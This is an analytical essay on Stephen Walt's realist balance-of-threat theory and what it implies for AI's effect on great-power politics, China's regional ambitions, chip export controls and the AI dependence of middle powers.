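# Stephen Walt's realist view of AI and world politics

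## Walt's career and his theory of how states respond to threats

Stephen Walt (born 1955) is an American political scientist, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School and a columnist for the magazine Foreign Policy. He belongs to the realist school, which explains world politics mainly as states seeking security and power with no authority above them. He is best known for balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states form alliances against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the most powerful one. Walt developed the theory in the 1980s, long before artificial intelligence became a foreign policy issue, but it bears on AI because it explains which states resist one that pulls ahead of the others, and why.

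Walt, the son of a physicist, grew up in California and went to Stanford. He then studied at Berkeley with Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave realism its modern form. He received his doctorate in 1983 and taught at Princeton and Chicago before moving to Harvard. His first book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), was based on his dissertation. He then published *Revolution and War* (1996) and *Taming American Power* (2005), which is about how other countries respond to US primacy. He and John Mearsheimer wrote *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007), about the influence of pro-Israel groups in Washington. *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018) argues for "offshore balancing", a strategy in which the United States commits forces abroad mainly when some state looks able to dominate a key region such as Europe or Asia.

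### Realism and the balance of power

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any government above states, not disorder. States trade, sign treaties and run air traffic control together every day, but a state under attack has no police to call. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), an interview with Fletcher Security Review, Walt compares realism to the theory of gravity. Engineers can build aircraft that fly, but their aircraft will crash if they ignore gravity.

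Anarchy creates the security dilemma. Suppose a state buys missiles purely to deter an attack. Its neighbour sees the missiles but cannot verify the motive, and knows that a later government may have different plans anyway. So even if neither government wants a war, the neighbour arms too, and the first state ends up no safer and possibly less safe.

"Balance of power" can mean the distribution of capabilities among states, or the theory that states act to stop any one of them from dominating. Realists call such action balancing, whether states build up their own strength or find allies. Siding with the threatening or stronger state is bandwagoning. Waltz expected states with a free choice to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them. Failed bids for dominance give this some support. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024), an explainer for a think tank that favours US restraint,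 lists those of the Habsburgs, Napoleonic France, Germany twice and Imperial Japan.

Realists disagree about what follows. Offensive realists, Mearsheimer above all, think great powers seek as much power as they can get, ideally dominance of their own region. Walt counts himself a defensive realist. On this view bids for dominance usually provoke resistance and fail, so states often do better with restraint. (His 2025 article on China, the subject of an episode of The International Security Podcast, argues from that position.)

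Much of this disagreement depends on a factual question about how states choose sides. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) states that if states balance, conquest is not worthwhile and a great power can leave remote regions alone. If they bandwagon, the loss of one country leads to the loss of others, and even worthless territory may be worth fighting for. American officials often expected such a chain of losses. In 1947, Dean Acheson warned the US cabinet that Soviet control of Greece would affect Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe. Walt studied alliances in large part to find out whether that fear was justified.

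### What makes a state threatening

Walt told Fletcher Security Review that he admired Waltz's theory but kept finding alliances that were much stronger than their opponents. *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt, 1988) gives figures for the clearest examples, the two world wars. Early in the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia left the war and the United States joined, the coalition's share rose to 51.7%. In the Second World War, American, British and Soviet defence spending was roughly 4.5 times Germany's. States that cared only about power should have stopped joining these coalitions well before that point. Walt's explanation is that Germany was weaker than the opposing coalition but behaved more dangerously than any of the coalition's members.

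Walt therefore replaced power with threat, which he divided into four parts. The first is aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, such as population, industry and wealth. A state with more resources can do more harm, so Walt kept Waltz's variable as one of the four. The second is geographic proximity, because a nearby state can use its strength against others more easily than a distant one. The third is offensive power, the capacity to attack and take territory. An army built for conquest alarms neighbours more than an army of equal cost built for defence. The fourth is how aggressive other governments perceive a state's intentions to be. A state that seems determined to seize land or choose other countries' rulers will provoke resistance even if it is only moderately strong.

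The theory assigns no numerical weights to these four factors. Other things being equal, more of any one of them means more threat. But when they conflict, as with a strong but distant state and a weaker but more belligerent neighbour, an analyst has to judge which matters more. Walt concedes that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but replies that a balance of power is too. His reply is fair up to a point, although counting steel output and divisions is surely easier than gauging what a foreign government wants.

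Walt expects threatened states to balance most of the time, and *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) gives two reasons. A state that joins the dominant power has to trust in that power's continued goodwill, so joining partners who cannot easily dominate their allies is safer. A new ally also has more influence on the side that needs it more.

He allows for exceptions. According to Slantchev (2001), in *The Origins of Alliances*, a detailed summary of Walt's book, bandwagoning becomes more likely under three conditions:

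- The state is too weak to add much to a defensive coalition but exposed enough to suffer for joining one.
- No useful allies are available.
- The outcome of a war already looks certain, so that there is little left to deter or defeat.

Too much confidence in allies has a different effect. It encourages buck-passing, where a state leaves the costs of resistance to others.

### The evidence from the Middle East and the Cold War

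The 1985 article set out the argument, and the book tested it on Middle Eastern diplomacy from 1955 to 1979. The region was a good choice in one respect, because if ideology or aid drove alignment, the effect should have been visible there. Alliances formed and collapsed every few years among states with similar languages and, often, similar official ideologies, while both superpowers offered arms and money.

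The response of Arab states to Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser illustrates the theory. In 1955 Iraq sought regional leadership through the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed treaty network. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and sided with Egypt, and by the end of 1956 Jordan and Yemen had too. That success made Nasser seem more dangerous to his neighbours than Iraq. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan, with American encouragement, broke with him and aligned with Iraq. Arab states formed an effective coalition against Israel only in 1973, after Nasser's death had ended Egypt's bid for dominance.

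Across the whole period, as Slantchev reports, Walt found that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances and that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. The superpowers chose partners to balance each other, while regional states mostly ignored the global balance and worried about their neighbours. Ideology had a modest effect and could divide the states that shared it. Pan-Arabism, for example, called for unity under one leader, which made every would-be leader a threat to the rest. Aid gave the superpowers little control over their clients, because clients could turn to the other superpower and usually cared more than their patron about the matter in dispute.

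In his 1988 article, Walt extended the test to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran in 1946 is perhaps the most telling case, because one would expect a weak state beside a great power to bandwagon. Soviet troops had stayed after the war, and the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, began by making concessions, even taking members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. The concessions brought him nothing, and in October he expelled the Tudeh ministers. The United States had not yet offered any concrete help, though its ambassador was privately urging him on.

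The Cold War is a good example, and Walt gives figures for it. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%. American air and naval forces and the American stock of deliverable atomic weapons were also far superior. If states balanced against power alone, most of them should have sided with the Soviet Union. Instead, by the late 1980s the American coalition led the Soviet one by more than 3 to 1 in national product and nearly 2 to 1 in population, and it spent about 15% more on its military.

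The United States had more aggregate power, which on its own would wrongly predict alliances against it. On proximity, the Soviet Union bordered or lay close to many middle-sized powers in Europe and Asia, while two oceans separated them from the United States. On offensive power, the Soviet Union kept a large army suited to taking territory. On intentions, Soviet leaders openly meant to spread communism, while the United States had no territorial ambitions in Europe or Asia. The Soviet Union was therefore the greater threat on three of the four parts, and the alliances formed against it.

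Because those three factors coincided, the example cannot show which of them produced the result. It was also one of the puzzles that led Walt to the theory, so it is no surprise that the theory fits it. Later cases make better tests. Walt points to Finland and Sweden, which stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War and joined after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia was weaker than the Soviet Union had been, but it looked more willing to take risks.

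### Two objections

Randall Schweller calls the theory impressive and thinks it survived its earlier critics, but he argues that Walt's definitions determine the result in advance. Waltz had used "bandwagoning" to mean joining the stronger side. Walt redefined it as aligning with the source of danger, and then looked only at states that faced a serious external threat. Schweller argues that balancing will nearly always be more common than bandwagoning in such a sample, which leaves out states that join a winner for a share of the spoils.

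Many states have joined the stronger side for gain. This was Mussolini's main reason for declaring war on France in 1940, and Stalin's for being eager to fight Japan in 1945. For Schweller, states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get what they want, so the two are not opposite responses to the same problem. He says realists of Walt's generation had come to write as if every state were satisfied with what it had.

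Walt had named this motive in 1985 and used the same two episodes to illustrate it. A defender of the theory can also say that the existence of opportunistic states does not refute a claim about how threatened states behave. Schweller partly grants this when he describes Walt's work as a theory of responses to external threats and not of alliances in general. That reading seems right, but it is narrower than Walt's unqualified statement that balancing "predominates in international politics". His cases cannot support a claim that broad.

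The other objection is that if nobody can observe intentions directly, an analyst may be tempted to infer them from how states behaved. If states balanced, the analyst concludes that they felt threatened, and if they did not balance, that the threat was unclear. The dispute over the 1930s shows how this can happen. Robert Kaufman, another critic of Walt's theory, argued that Hitler had given ample warning, so the democracies' slow response counts against the theory. Walt answered that Hitler's aims were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds this answer convincing. It may well be correct as history, but a theory that can explain delay by unclear threats and action by clear ones needs a way to measure clarity that does not depend on how states responded.

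John Vasquez broadened the charge in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997). Using a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, he argued that realists kept amending their theories to fit awkward facts, which he took as a sign of decline. Walt replied in *The Progressive Power of Realism* (1997) that historians and philosophers of science had largely abandoned Lakatos's model, that Vasquez mistook healthy disagreement among realists for decay, and that he had overlooked much of the relevant work. The exchange does not quite settle the problem of intentions. In practice, researchers can address it by judging a state's intentions from evidence that predates the alignment, such as speeches, territorial claims and war plans, and then seeing what other states do.

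### The United States as the threat

Walt's column of 23 January 2026 comes close to a test of that kind, with his own country as the source of danger. The United States had long been an awkward case for balance-of-power theory, because it was the only superpower left after the Soviet collapse, yet hardly anyone but a few weak "rogue" states openly balanced against it. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, explains this by how little it threatened its allies. They stayed on out of habit and caution, and because they thought US protection was a good bargain. The United States also didn't want their territory and directed its worst behavior at other countries. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had more reason to worry, and did more to resist.

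Walt argues that Donald Trump's second term changed American intentions but not geography. Trump repeatedly proclaimed expansionist aims towards Canada, Greenland and Panama, used tariffs to extract concessions, and threatened force against Denmark, a loyal ally. He made these statements publicly, before the reactions that Walt wants to explain. Walt cites Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who travelled to Beijing to outline a "new strategic partnership" and told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries caught between the great powers could combine instead of competing for favour. Walt thinks European leaders were also taking a firmer stance.

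Canada meets some of Walt's own conditions for bandwagoning. It is much weaker than its neighbour, and McCallion cites it as a country that has long accepted a place in the American sphere of influence. A Canadian turn towards other partners would therefore be stronger evidence of balancing than a French one. However, the allies first responded with flattery, gifts and small concessions. Walt puts their slowness down to what they would lose by breaking with the United States and the difficulty of organising a counterweight. This is plausible, but it again lets the theory fit both the delay and the resistance. A speech, a visit and a change of tone in Europe also fall well short of an alliance. Walt opens the column by asking whether balancing has begun, and he thinks the United States could still stop the erosion of its partnerships by giving up its predatory policies, though he does not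 sound as if he expects it to.

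## What Walt has said about AI, and what his theory implies

Walt has said little about AI. He does not appear to have written a column about it, so readers have to piece his view together from two interviews and a passing remark.

Walt's fullest statement on AI is an answer he gave James Lindsay, who hosts a podcast on US foreign policy, some time after May 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New U.S. Grand Strategy*, Lindsay asked whether AI was a "game changer" that would create challenges for realism or just one more scientific development. "I don't think artificial intelligence is going to make realism obsolete," Walt replied. His reason was that thinkers in ancient China and ancient India, as well as in the West, reached realist conclusions about political units with no central authority above them, and he does not expect AI to change that. He added that rapid technological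 change is altering strategy and military competition, and raises problems for which he has no compelling answers.

It would be easy to report this as Walt doubting that AI matters much, but he did not say that.

### Three claims about AI

People who say that AI will change world politics may mean that it will change which states are powerful (the power claim), how states fight and compete (the conduct claim), or the system itself, in which states have no higher authority (the system claim). One of these claims can be true while another is false. Ironclad warships made wooden fleets obsolete within a few years of 1860 and changed how navies fought, but states still had no government above them.

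Walt rejects the system claim and accepts the conduct claim. His example of the conduct claim is the large aircraft carrier. The United States is very good at operating carriers and has spent billions of dollars on them, but drones now look extremely lethal, especially with help from AI and better surveillance. He calls the move from such older systems to newer ones "a very tricky technical problem". He thinks the United States handled such problems much better than the Soviet Union did, partly because it spent more money on thinking them through, and he hopes, but does not predict, that this will continue. Walt is often willing to admit ignorance. After a conference where his colleagues' knowledge impressed him, he wrote a column called *5 Very Important Things About the World Nobody Knows* (2019).

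One has to infer Walt's position on the power claim. He told Lindsay that hard power in the modern world depends on being at the cutting edge of science and technology. He was criticising the Trump administration's cuts to research, not discussing AI, but AI is an obvious example. So he would presumably agree that a lead in AI makes a state stronger, though he has not said how much stronger.

Walt (2025) mentions AI only in passing in his Thanksgiving column, *The Top 10 Reasons to Be Thankful in 2025*. He says AI and related developments could raise productivity "by leaps and bounds" and justify very high share prices, but after noting that he is not an economist, he also lists signs of a bubble. Under his theory, countries that got more of these productivity gains than others would become more powerful, but the column is about financial markets and he does not draw that conclusion. He also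 thanks Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, as one of the writers and thinkers who had informed or challenged him that year, but does not say how Suleyman did so.

In an earlier interview, in February 2024, Fletcher Security Review asked Walt where the study of international relations was heading. He answered that events drive the field. Nuclear weapons forced scholars to work out what the weapons meant, which led to deterrence theory and theories of arms control. He expected AI to require similar work on the balance of power and much else. This is compatible with what he later told Lindsay, because deterrence theory was new thinking about states that still had no authority above them.

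Around 2010, Walt wrote posts for Foreign Policy on a narrower question about an earlier technology, whether the cyber threat was exaggerated. That question belongs with the conduct claim because it concerns how much harm states can do each other with a new tool.

The argument from realism's age is weaker than it sounds. Realist thinkers did flourish in ancient China, during the centuries when several kingdoms fought for survival. The other kingdoms repeatedly formed alliances against Qin, but the alliances broke down, and in 221 BC Qin conquered the last of them and founded an empire with a central authority. Walt claims only that realism describes how political units behave when there is no authority above them. AI could therefore make the claim irrelevant without making it false, by helping one state conquer the others, as Qin did. Walt did not discuss this possibility, which is understandable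 in a short answer near the end of a podcast.

### An argument built from Walt's theory

Walt has not published an argument about how AI will affect relations between states, but his theory supports the one below, most of which other realists could accept. The general principles in steps 1, 2 and 4 are Walt's. Their application to AI is an inference, as is all of step 3.

1. No world government appears.
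2. States therefore continue to fear one another.
3. If AI gives one state an advantage, its rivals copy the advantage or find a way to counter it.
4. States that feel threatened by the leader balance against it.

If all four hold, AI may change the ranking of states and the weapons they use, but no state comes to dominate the rest.

**No world government.** Walt has often said, about world politics in general, that there is no effective world government. In British Online Archives' *In Conversation with Stephen M. Walt*, he says that this forces major powers to compete for security and advantage. The historian Niall Ferguson sees nothing resembling such a government for AI. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, with no meaningful regulation of either and little sign of an arms control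 agreement.

An agreement would not make this step false anyway, since treaties are common under anarchy. That would take a body that could enforce rules on the strongest states against their will. Walt's remarks to Fletcher Security Review about climate change suggest why he would doubt that such a body is coming. States may disagree about how serious a problem is, how best to solve it and who should pay, and nobody can compel them to comply. AI looks harder than climate change in at least one respect, because the states that would have to hold back are also those that expect to gain most from going ahead. This step would also be false if one state became the government, as Qin did.

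**Continued fear.** AI probably makes the security dilemma worse, because states can't observe a rival's software capabilities as easily as its missile silos, which satellites can photograph. In discussing China's rise, Walt makes the related point that rapid shifts in power encourage miscalculation because nobody knows who would win a real test of strength.

This step would fail if governments could check each other's capabilities and promises well enough to stop worrying, and AI might conceivably help them do so. It would also fail if something else removed the motive for conflict. Liberal scholars propose trade, democracy and international institutions. Walt told Lindsay that these matter less than liberals think, that the evidence for peace among democracies is mixed at best, and that many cases refute the idea that economic ties are a strong barrier to war. But in his own theory, a state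 that led in AI and seemed to have no wish to push others around would frighten them less, so this step is stronger in some cases than in others.

**Copying and countering.** The argument depends most on this step. Copying requires diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developers to rivals and other users. Experts disagree about how quickly AI will spread. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman that Kritik Bakis republished, describes both views. Some people expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and costlier, giving the first state a lasting advantage.

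Countering a military advantage can be easier than copying it, because a rival only needs a way to weaken it. To take Walt's example of aircraft carriers, a state that could never afford a fleet of them may not need one if it can threaten its rival's carriers with drones. Lindsay similarly worried in the interview that large numbers of cheap weapons could overwhelm the traditional American advantage in quality.

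The step fails if a lead grows faster than rivals can copy it and the leader can also defeat their countermeasures. Superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in all fields, is the usual candidate for producing such a lead. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal reports that many leaders of AI companies expect "scaling laws" to continue, meaning that models improve at predictable rates as developers increase data, computing power and model size. If they are right, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and would transform geopolitics. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Alex Weisiger (2025) considers artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He does not try to judge how soon it will come, but thinks it would probably give the country that developed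 it military advantages. That is compatible with the realist argument if the advantages are temporary.

A lead in AI would add to a state's total resources and probably to its offensive power, two of the four factors that Walt says make a state threatening. It would not by itself make the state's intentions more aggressive. So his theory predicts that other states will unite against a leading state that uses AI to coerce them, but not that they will automatically unite against whichever state leads.

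Geography could matter less, since oceans offer little protection against attacks through computer networks. If AI makes such attacks much more powerful, a distant leader will look more dangerous than distant leaders did in the past. Walt has not said this, but it follows from his list of what makes a state threatening.

Balancing could also fail because it comes too late. If one state had a decisive lead, most countries would probably meet Walt's conditions for bandwagoning. The coalitions that defeated Germany took years to assemble, and a lead that became decisive within months would not leave that much time.

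Walt's answer to Lindsay needs only the first two steps. If states have no government above them and still fear each other, realism is not obsolete, however unequal they become. The claim that AI will not let one state dominate the others needs all four steps, and Walt has not made that claim. The power claim and the system claim also partly overlap. If one state gets so far ahead that it can impose its will on all the others, the system has changed along with who is powerful. Whether that can happen depends largely on how hard AI is to copy or counter, which is a question about technology that can't be settled using realist theory.

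### The nuclear comparison

The atomic bomb is the natural precedent, because the United States was the only state to have it for four years. It used the bomb against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until 29 August 1949.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy, inspect countries and punish violators. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and the plan failed. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was rushing to build its own bomb, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American one. Its first device, which closely followed an American design, ended the American monopoly in 1949. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date.

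The atomic monopoly also benefited the United States less than one might expect. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet Union had a very large army in Europe. In April 1949, several months before the first Soviet atomic test, Western European states allied with the only country that had atomic weapons instead of balancing against it, which fits Walt's theory better than Waltz's.

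Realists still disagree about what nuclear weapons changed, a dispute Walt described to Fletcher Security Review. Kenneth Waltz regarded the weapons as a feature of particular states and not of the international system, in which each state still had to look after itself. But he and Robert Jervis thought them revolutionary, because no possible gain would justify attacking a country that could retaliate with them. They expected a long peace and much less rivalry. John Mearsheimer and Keir Lieber think the weapons changed rather little, and that states began competing for the ability to strike first.

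Walt says he is "sort of torn" about the nuclear revolution. He finds the case for it very powerful and accepts that nuclear weapons do an extraordinary amount to protect the major nuclear powers from attack. But he also observes that those powers do not act as if they believed it, and that they waste money and effort looking for nuclear weapons they could use. In other words, he rejects the system claim about nuclear weapons and is undecided about part of the conduct claim, which is close to his position on AI. His observation about wasted effort also implies that even if AI gave governments excellent reasons to cooperate, such as a shared danger of accidents, a realist would not assume that governments would act on them.

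The nuclear precedent is less reassuring than it first appears. Some Americans called for a preventive war while the American monopoly lasted, but the Truman administration chose not to fight one. The episode shows that a rival can catch up when the leader allows it, and a future leader in AI might not allow it. Atomic bombs also did not help physicists design better bombs, whereas AI can speed up AI research, so a lead in AI might widen over time. Finally, a country can deter an attack with far fewer nuclear weapons than its enemy has, but the second-best AI might not offer similar protection.

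The realists' case is helped by one difference from 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Today's leader in AI faces several nuclear-armed countries, and it would have to find a way to neutralise their arsenals before it could dominate them. Until it did, even one far behind in AI could threaten to destroy its cities.

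## Walt on China, technology and the choices of other states

China is the United States' main rival in AI, and Walt has written much more about China than about AI. His main question is whether China could become a regional hegemon, a state so strong that no neighbour can seriously challenge it. In 2025 he thought an attempt by China to become one would probably fail. By May 2026 he was less confident, mostly because of US actions and only slightly because of technology.

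### Why Walt expected a Chinese bid to fail

A great power has good reasons to want to dominate its region. In *Stop Worrying About Chinese Hegemony in Asia* (2023), Walt explains that a state that does so has little to fear close to home, is harder to blockade and can expect deference from weaker neighbours. It can also send forces to other parts of the world more easily, which has worried American leaders for at least a century. They have wanted other great powers to be too busy with their neighbours to threaten the Western Hemisphere.

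Offensive realists think these advantages make a bid for dominance worthwhile whenever a state has a real chance of success. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, Mearsheimer predicts that if China's economy keeps growing, it will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere. He also expects the United States to go to enormous lengths to stop it. Walt expects resistance too, but he and Mearsheimer disagree about whether China will try anyway.

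In *Hedging on Hegemony*, an article in the journal International Security, Walt (2025) argues that China would be unwise to try to dominate its region. In *The Realist Debate over How to Respond to China* (2025), the journal's podcast episode about the article, he says that past bids for regional dominance mostly ended in disaster. Napoleonic France lost a million soldiers, and its old monarchy was restored. Germany was divided for four decades, and Japan lost several million people. Walt blames the coalitions that formed against these states, and also modern nationalism, which made conquered peoples hard to rule.

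The United States is the only modern success, and Walt thinks its circumstances were nearly perfect. The European powers were far away and worried more about each other. Native American peoples resisted for a long time, but European diseases weakened them and they struggled to coordinate. The country also rose over a century or more, and worked to convince European governments that it did not mean to overturn the system of states. China's circumstances are less favourable, because its neighbours include India, Japan and Russia, and everyone can watch its military exercises.

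This record shows that bids for dominance are unwise, but not that they are rare. Germany tried again two decades after its first defeat, which fits Mearsheimer's view better than Walt's. Walt's best answer is that leaders make such bids when they see an opportunity and fear for their country's future, so other states can make a bid more or less tempting.

Jeff Friedman, the podcast's host, asked whether China could avoid provoking a coalition by moving in small steps, such as pressuring one neighbour or building an artificial island. Walt said he would tell Xi Jinping to do exactly that, but he doubted it would work because China's neighbours had already noticed its growing power and were arming and forming closer ties. Some could also acquire nuclear weapons.

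Friedman also had doubts about the coalition itself. He noted that Asian states are far apart, so some may hope to stay out of a war, that Japan and South Korea have a bitter history, and that no Asian state comes close to matching China's military. Walt conceded all this, but his first reassurance was that the United States had a large military presence in Asia and that there was "no sign that it's going anywhere". Much of his 2025 forecast therefore depended on the United States.

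Walt advised the United States to stay calm. It should keep forces that can fight effectively in Asia and press its allies to do more, but it should not suggest that it wants to end Communist Party rule, because a Chinese government that believed this might start a preventive war. Walt and the economist Dani Rodrik had proposed sorting relations with China into three groups: things the two countries agree not to do to each other, matters such as trade that they bargain over, and steps that each takes alone to protect its interests. These steps should go no further than protection requires and should not aim to weaken the other side.

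### What changed by May 2026

On 12 May 2026 Walt published the column *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening*. According to its abstract, there had always been reasons to doubt that Chinese hegemony was a real possibility "until now". According to AllMind's summary for investors, which has the same title, Walt blamed American policy under Trump: cuts to science funding, disruptive tariffs, a smaller diplomatic presence and the transfer of military resources to the Middle East.

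That transfer was large. Semafor's *What Asia fears more than a US-China showdown* describes a Marine unit leaving Okinawa for the Gulf, a carrier group leaving the South China Sea and missile defence batteries leaving South Korea. In Iran, the United States had also fired long-range missiles that it would need to defend Taiwan.

Walt changed his mind less than the titles of his columns suggest. In *Asia Has Three Possible Futures*, Walt (2019) had already described a future in which China keeps rising while the United States stumbles, through bad domestic policy or costly wars elsewhere. In that case, he wrote, Washington would probably give up its role in Asia, much as Britain gave way to the United States in the Western Hemisphere around 1900. China's neighbours might then try to balance against it without American help, but they would be weaker than China unless India had kept pace. He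 thought it more likely that China and the United States would stay roughly level and that most Asian states would side with Washington.

Walt repeated the warning in 2025. He published a column titled *Asia Is Getting Dangerously Unbalanced* on 1 April, and in the podcast that June he said that trade wars with America's partners could undermine the coalition and "make this article look silly in 30 years". In May 2026 he wrote that Chinese hegemony might be happening.

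Walt kept his theory and changed his assumption about the United States. That is a fair way to revise a conditional forecast, but it exposes a weakness. The forecast depended on whether the United States would neglect the coalition it led, and a theory about how states respond to threats cannot predict that.

The evidence from Asia is mixed. The Taipei Times (2026) reports a survey by the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore in which a slim majority of Southeast Asian respondents would choose China over the United States if forced to. Trump's leadership was named as the top geopolitical concern by 51.9%, ahead of China's behaviour. But these answers don't show that the respondents' countries are aligning with China, and most of those countries are too weak to decide the regional balance of power. The stronger American allies have fewer alternatives. Le-Thu (2026), in *The Allies Who Cannot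 Afford to Quit America*, argues that support from Washington is still their most effective deterrent against Chinese hegemony, even though Trump has called allies freeloaders and imposed steep tariffs on them.

### How the United States weakens its own position

Two months before the May column, Walt explained in *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, why American policy might have this effect. He defines a predatory hegemon as a dominant power that tries to take the larger share of every deal, with allies as well as rivals. All great powers do this to rivals. He says a benign hegemon accepts deals in which its partners gain more than it does, because it expects to be safer and richer when they prosper.

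The predatory approach works at first because allies depend on American markets and protection. Japan and South Korea, for example, promised large investments in the United States in return for lower tariffs. But each demand gives allies another reason to reduce their dependence, and American leverage shrinks as they do. Walt cites Canada's goal of doubling its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and the European Union's new trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur.

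If the United States never carries out its threats to withdraw protection, allies will eventually stop believing them, but if it does, it has nothing left to threaten those allies with. Walt also points out that a country that negotiates separately with nearly 200 others will struggle to check whether they keep their promises. For example, China never bought all the American goods it had agreed to buy in a 2020 trade deal, and the United States opened an investigation only in October 2025.

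Other countries have alternatives to the United States. China's share of world goods exports rose from under 1% in 1950 to about 15%, while the American share fell from 16% to 8%. Vietnam, one of Walt's own examples, shows how quickly a partner can move away. In June 2025 he cited its improved relations with the United States as a sign of balancing against China. In the 2026 essay he reports that Vietnam had expanded its military ties with Russia over the past year, reversing its earlier efforts to move closer to the United States.

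Walt does not expect a vast coalition against the United States because he considers it too strong and too well placed. This is consistent with his fear of Chinese hegemony, since China would not need American allies to join it, only to stop resisting. In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Doshi argues that China now has greater scale than the United States in most of the ways that matter, so Washington can balance it only by pooling economic, technological and military capacity with partners.

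### Chips, export controls and technological rivalry

Walt treats technology as one of several sources of national power. In September 2019 he wrote that China's improving technology might let it field weapons that match or surpass American ones. In June 2025 he mentioned American efforts to slow Chinese technological progress only as evidence that Washington had recognised China as a long-term rival, and did not say whether he approved of them. In the 2026 essay he notes that China is becoming a leader in many scientific fields and controls the market for refined rare-earth elements, on which the United States depends.

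Walt's most specific comment on chips is about corruption. He writes that influential figures in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere bought billions of dollars of tokens from the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Around the same time, the Emirates obtained special access to advanced chips that are normally under strict export controls. He uses the episode to show how Trump profits from his office, and does not discuss what the chips could do. AllMind's summary of the May 2026 column mentions science cuts but not AI.

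One can still apply Walt's three groups to export controls. A ban on selling chips for Chinese weapons would count as self-protection, but a ban meant to hold back the whole Chinese economy would not. Because the same advanced chips can serve an army, a hospital or a bank, China may see a ban aimed at its weapons as an attempt to hold back its economy.

Export controls may also fail. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The article describes today's controls on China as similarly porous. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* adds that smuggling is only part of the problem,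 because AI capabilities no longer depend on hardware as much as the policy assumes.

### A middle power that buys its AI abroad

This hypothetical example applies Walt's theory to AI and is not his own. A middle-sized country in Southeast Asia has no advanced chip industry. Its banks, hospitals and ministries depend on American AI models, which run in data centres full of American-designed chips. China claims some of the country's waters.

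It has few alternative suppliers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. That left roughly 10% for every other country combined. The government might rate the two powers like this:

| Part of threat | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Most of the world's AI computing power; larger economy at market prices | Second in computing power; larger economy after adjusting for prices |
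| Proximity | An ocean away, but able to cut off AI services from there | Close by |
| Offensive power | Strong forces, mostly based elsewhere | Strong forces within easy reach |
| Perceived intentions | No claim on its territory, but may use chips to extract concessions | Claims some of its waters |

China looks more dangerous on proximity and intentions, and probably on offensive power, but the United States has more power over the country's AI. The ability to switch off a country's hospitals could count as offensive power, but this stretches Walt's term, which is about attacking and taking territory. Since the theory has no fixed weights, the government has to judge which danger is worse, and most governments would rather lose a software supplier than territory.

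It would therefore balance against China with American help, as long as the United States kept forces nearby and supplied chips on predictable terms. Depending on American AI would be tolerable, even useful, because it would give American companies a stake in the country.

A state would be tempted to bandwagon with China if American forces left and no other strong partner was available. Walt gave similar conditions for bandwagoning in the 1980s. Chinese AI would then make switching sides easier, but would not be the reason for it. If Washington threatened to cut off chips and the state had no substitute, it might instead give in and bandwagon with the United States.

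If both powers seemed moderately threatening and neither threat was urgent, the country would spread its dependence. It could keep using American cloud services for some purposes and run downloadable Chinese models on its own machines for others. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model a government has already downloaded, but the government would still need chips to run it and would have to look abroad for better versions. The country could also share data centres with other middle powers, but together they have so little of the world's computing power that they could not soon replace either supplier.

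American chip policy affects this choice. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. It is meant to stop smuggling to China, but buyers might also see it as a way for Washington to keep control over chips they have paid for. That suspicion would be reasonable if the United States already had a habit of extracting concessions.

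If the same country were in South America, the United States would be the nearer power, and in *The Predatory Hegemon* Walt condemns the US seizure of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. China would be far away and would claim none of the country's territory. Chinese suppliers would therefore look safer, even with the same chips and models. On this theory, AI dependence matters, but a government will judge it partly by where the supplier is and what else the supplier seems to want.

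### Restraint and the fear of losing the lead

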